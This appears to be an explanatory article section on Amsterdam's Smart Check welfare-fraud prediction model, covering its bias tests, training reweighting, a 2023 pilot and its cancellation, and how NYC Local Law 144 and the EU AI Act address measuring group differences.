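The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who tended to wrongly flag Dutch people and women more often.

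To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records were worth investigating. Multiplying the weights of the 40 Western applicants worth investigating and the 40 non-Western applicants not worth investigating by 1.25, and everyone else's by 0.83, makes the weighted base rate 50% in both groups. Characteristics that merely reveal nationality are then less useful for predicting the labels. Whether this brings the model's predictions closer to the truth depends on why the base rates differed. The labels came from investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

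After the reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, that the system treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in positive predictive value had grown, and that the model had become less fair to parents, a group the city hadn't checked.

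The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a pilot in mid-2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the excess investigations. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the difference would be 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3. Because both the applicants and the model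 were new, the pilot can't show that reweighting caused the reversal. It does show that passing a fairness test on earlier applications didn't guarantee passing it on later ones.

European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so city officials ran the reporters' tests and returned totals. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and some of its figures differed from those it had published. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

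### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to improve the algorithm. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

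Better predictions would not have satisfied every critic. In March 2022 the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, told the city to abandon the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, objected that equalizing results by nationality could still leave migrant women badly treated. Multicalibration addresses a similar problem by checking predictions within overlapping groups, but a pilot of 1,600 people would contain too few cases to check many of those groups.

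When the city ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. The pilot led to more investigations without better results, which gave the city good reason not to adopt the model but did not show that the caseworkers were fairer.

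### What the law requires institutions to measure

Amsterdam chose its own measure of fairness, and British police chiefs chose their own threshold. Laws on automated decisions now require some institutions to measure differences between groups, but they mostly don't specify how large a difference is acceptable.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest minorities can go unmeasured. As in the pymetrics study, the ratios don't show whether the tool picks good workers.

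The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to measure accuracy. Under its original timetable, the duties for high-risk uses, which include hiring and assessing eligibility for public benefits, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on either date should check the Act's current text.

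Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups on whom institutions will use it. The technical documentation must also give the system's accuracy for those groups. The Act doesn't require equal accuracy across groups or specify which error rates to report. A developer could arguably meet the duty to document group accuracy by reporting that Smart Check was right about 60% of Dutch and 58% of non-Dutch applicants, without mentioning that its false positive rates were 26% and 44%.
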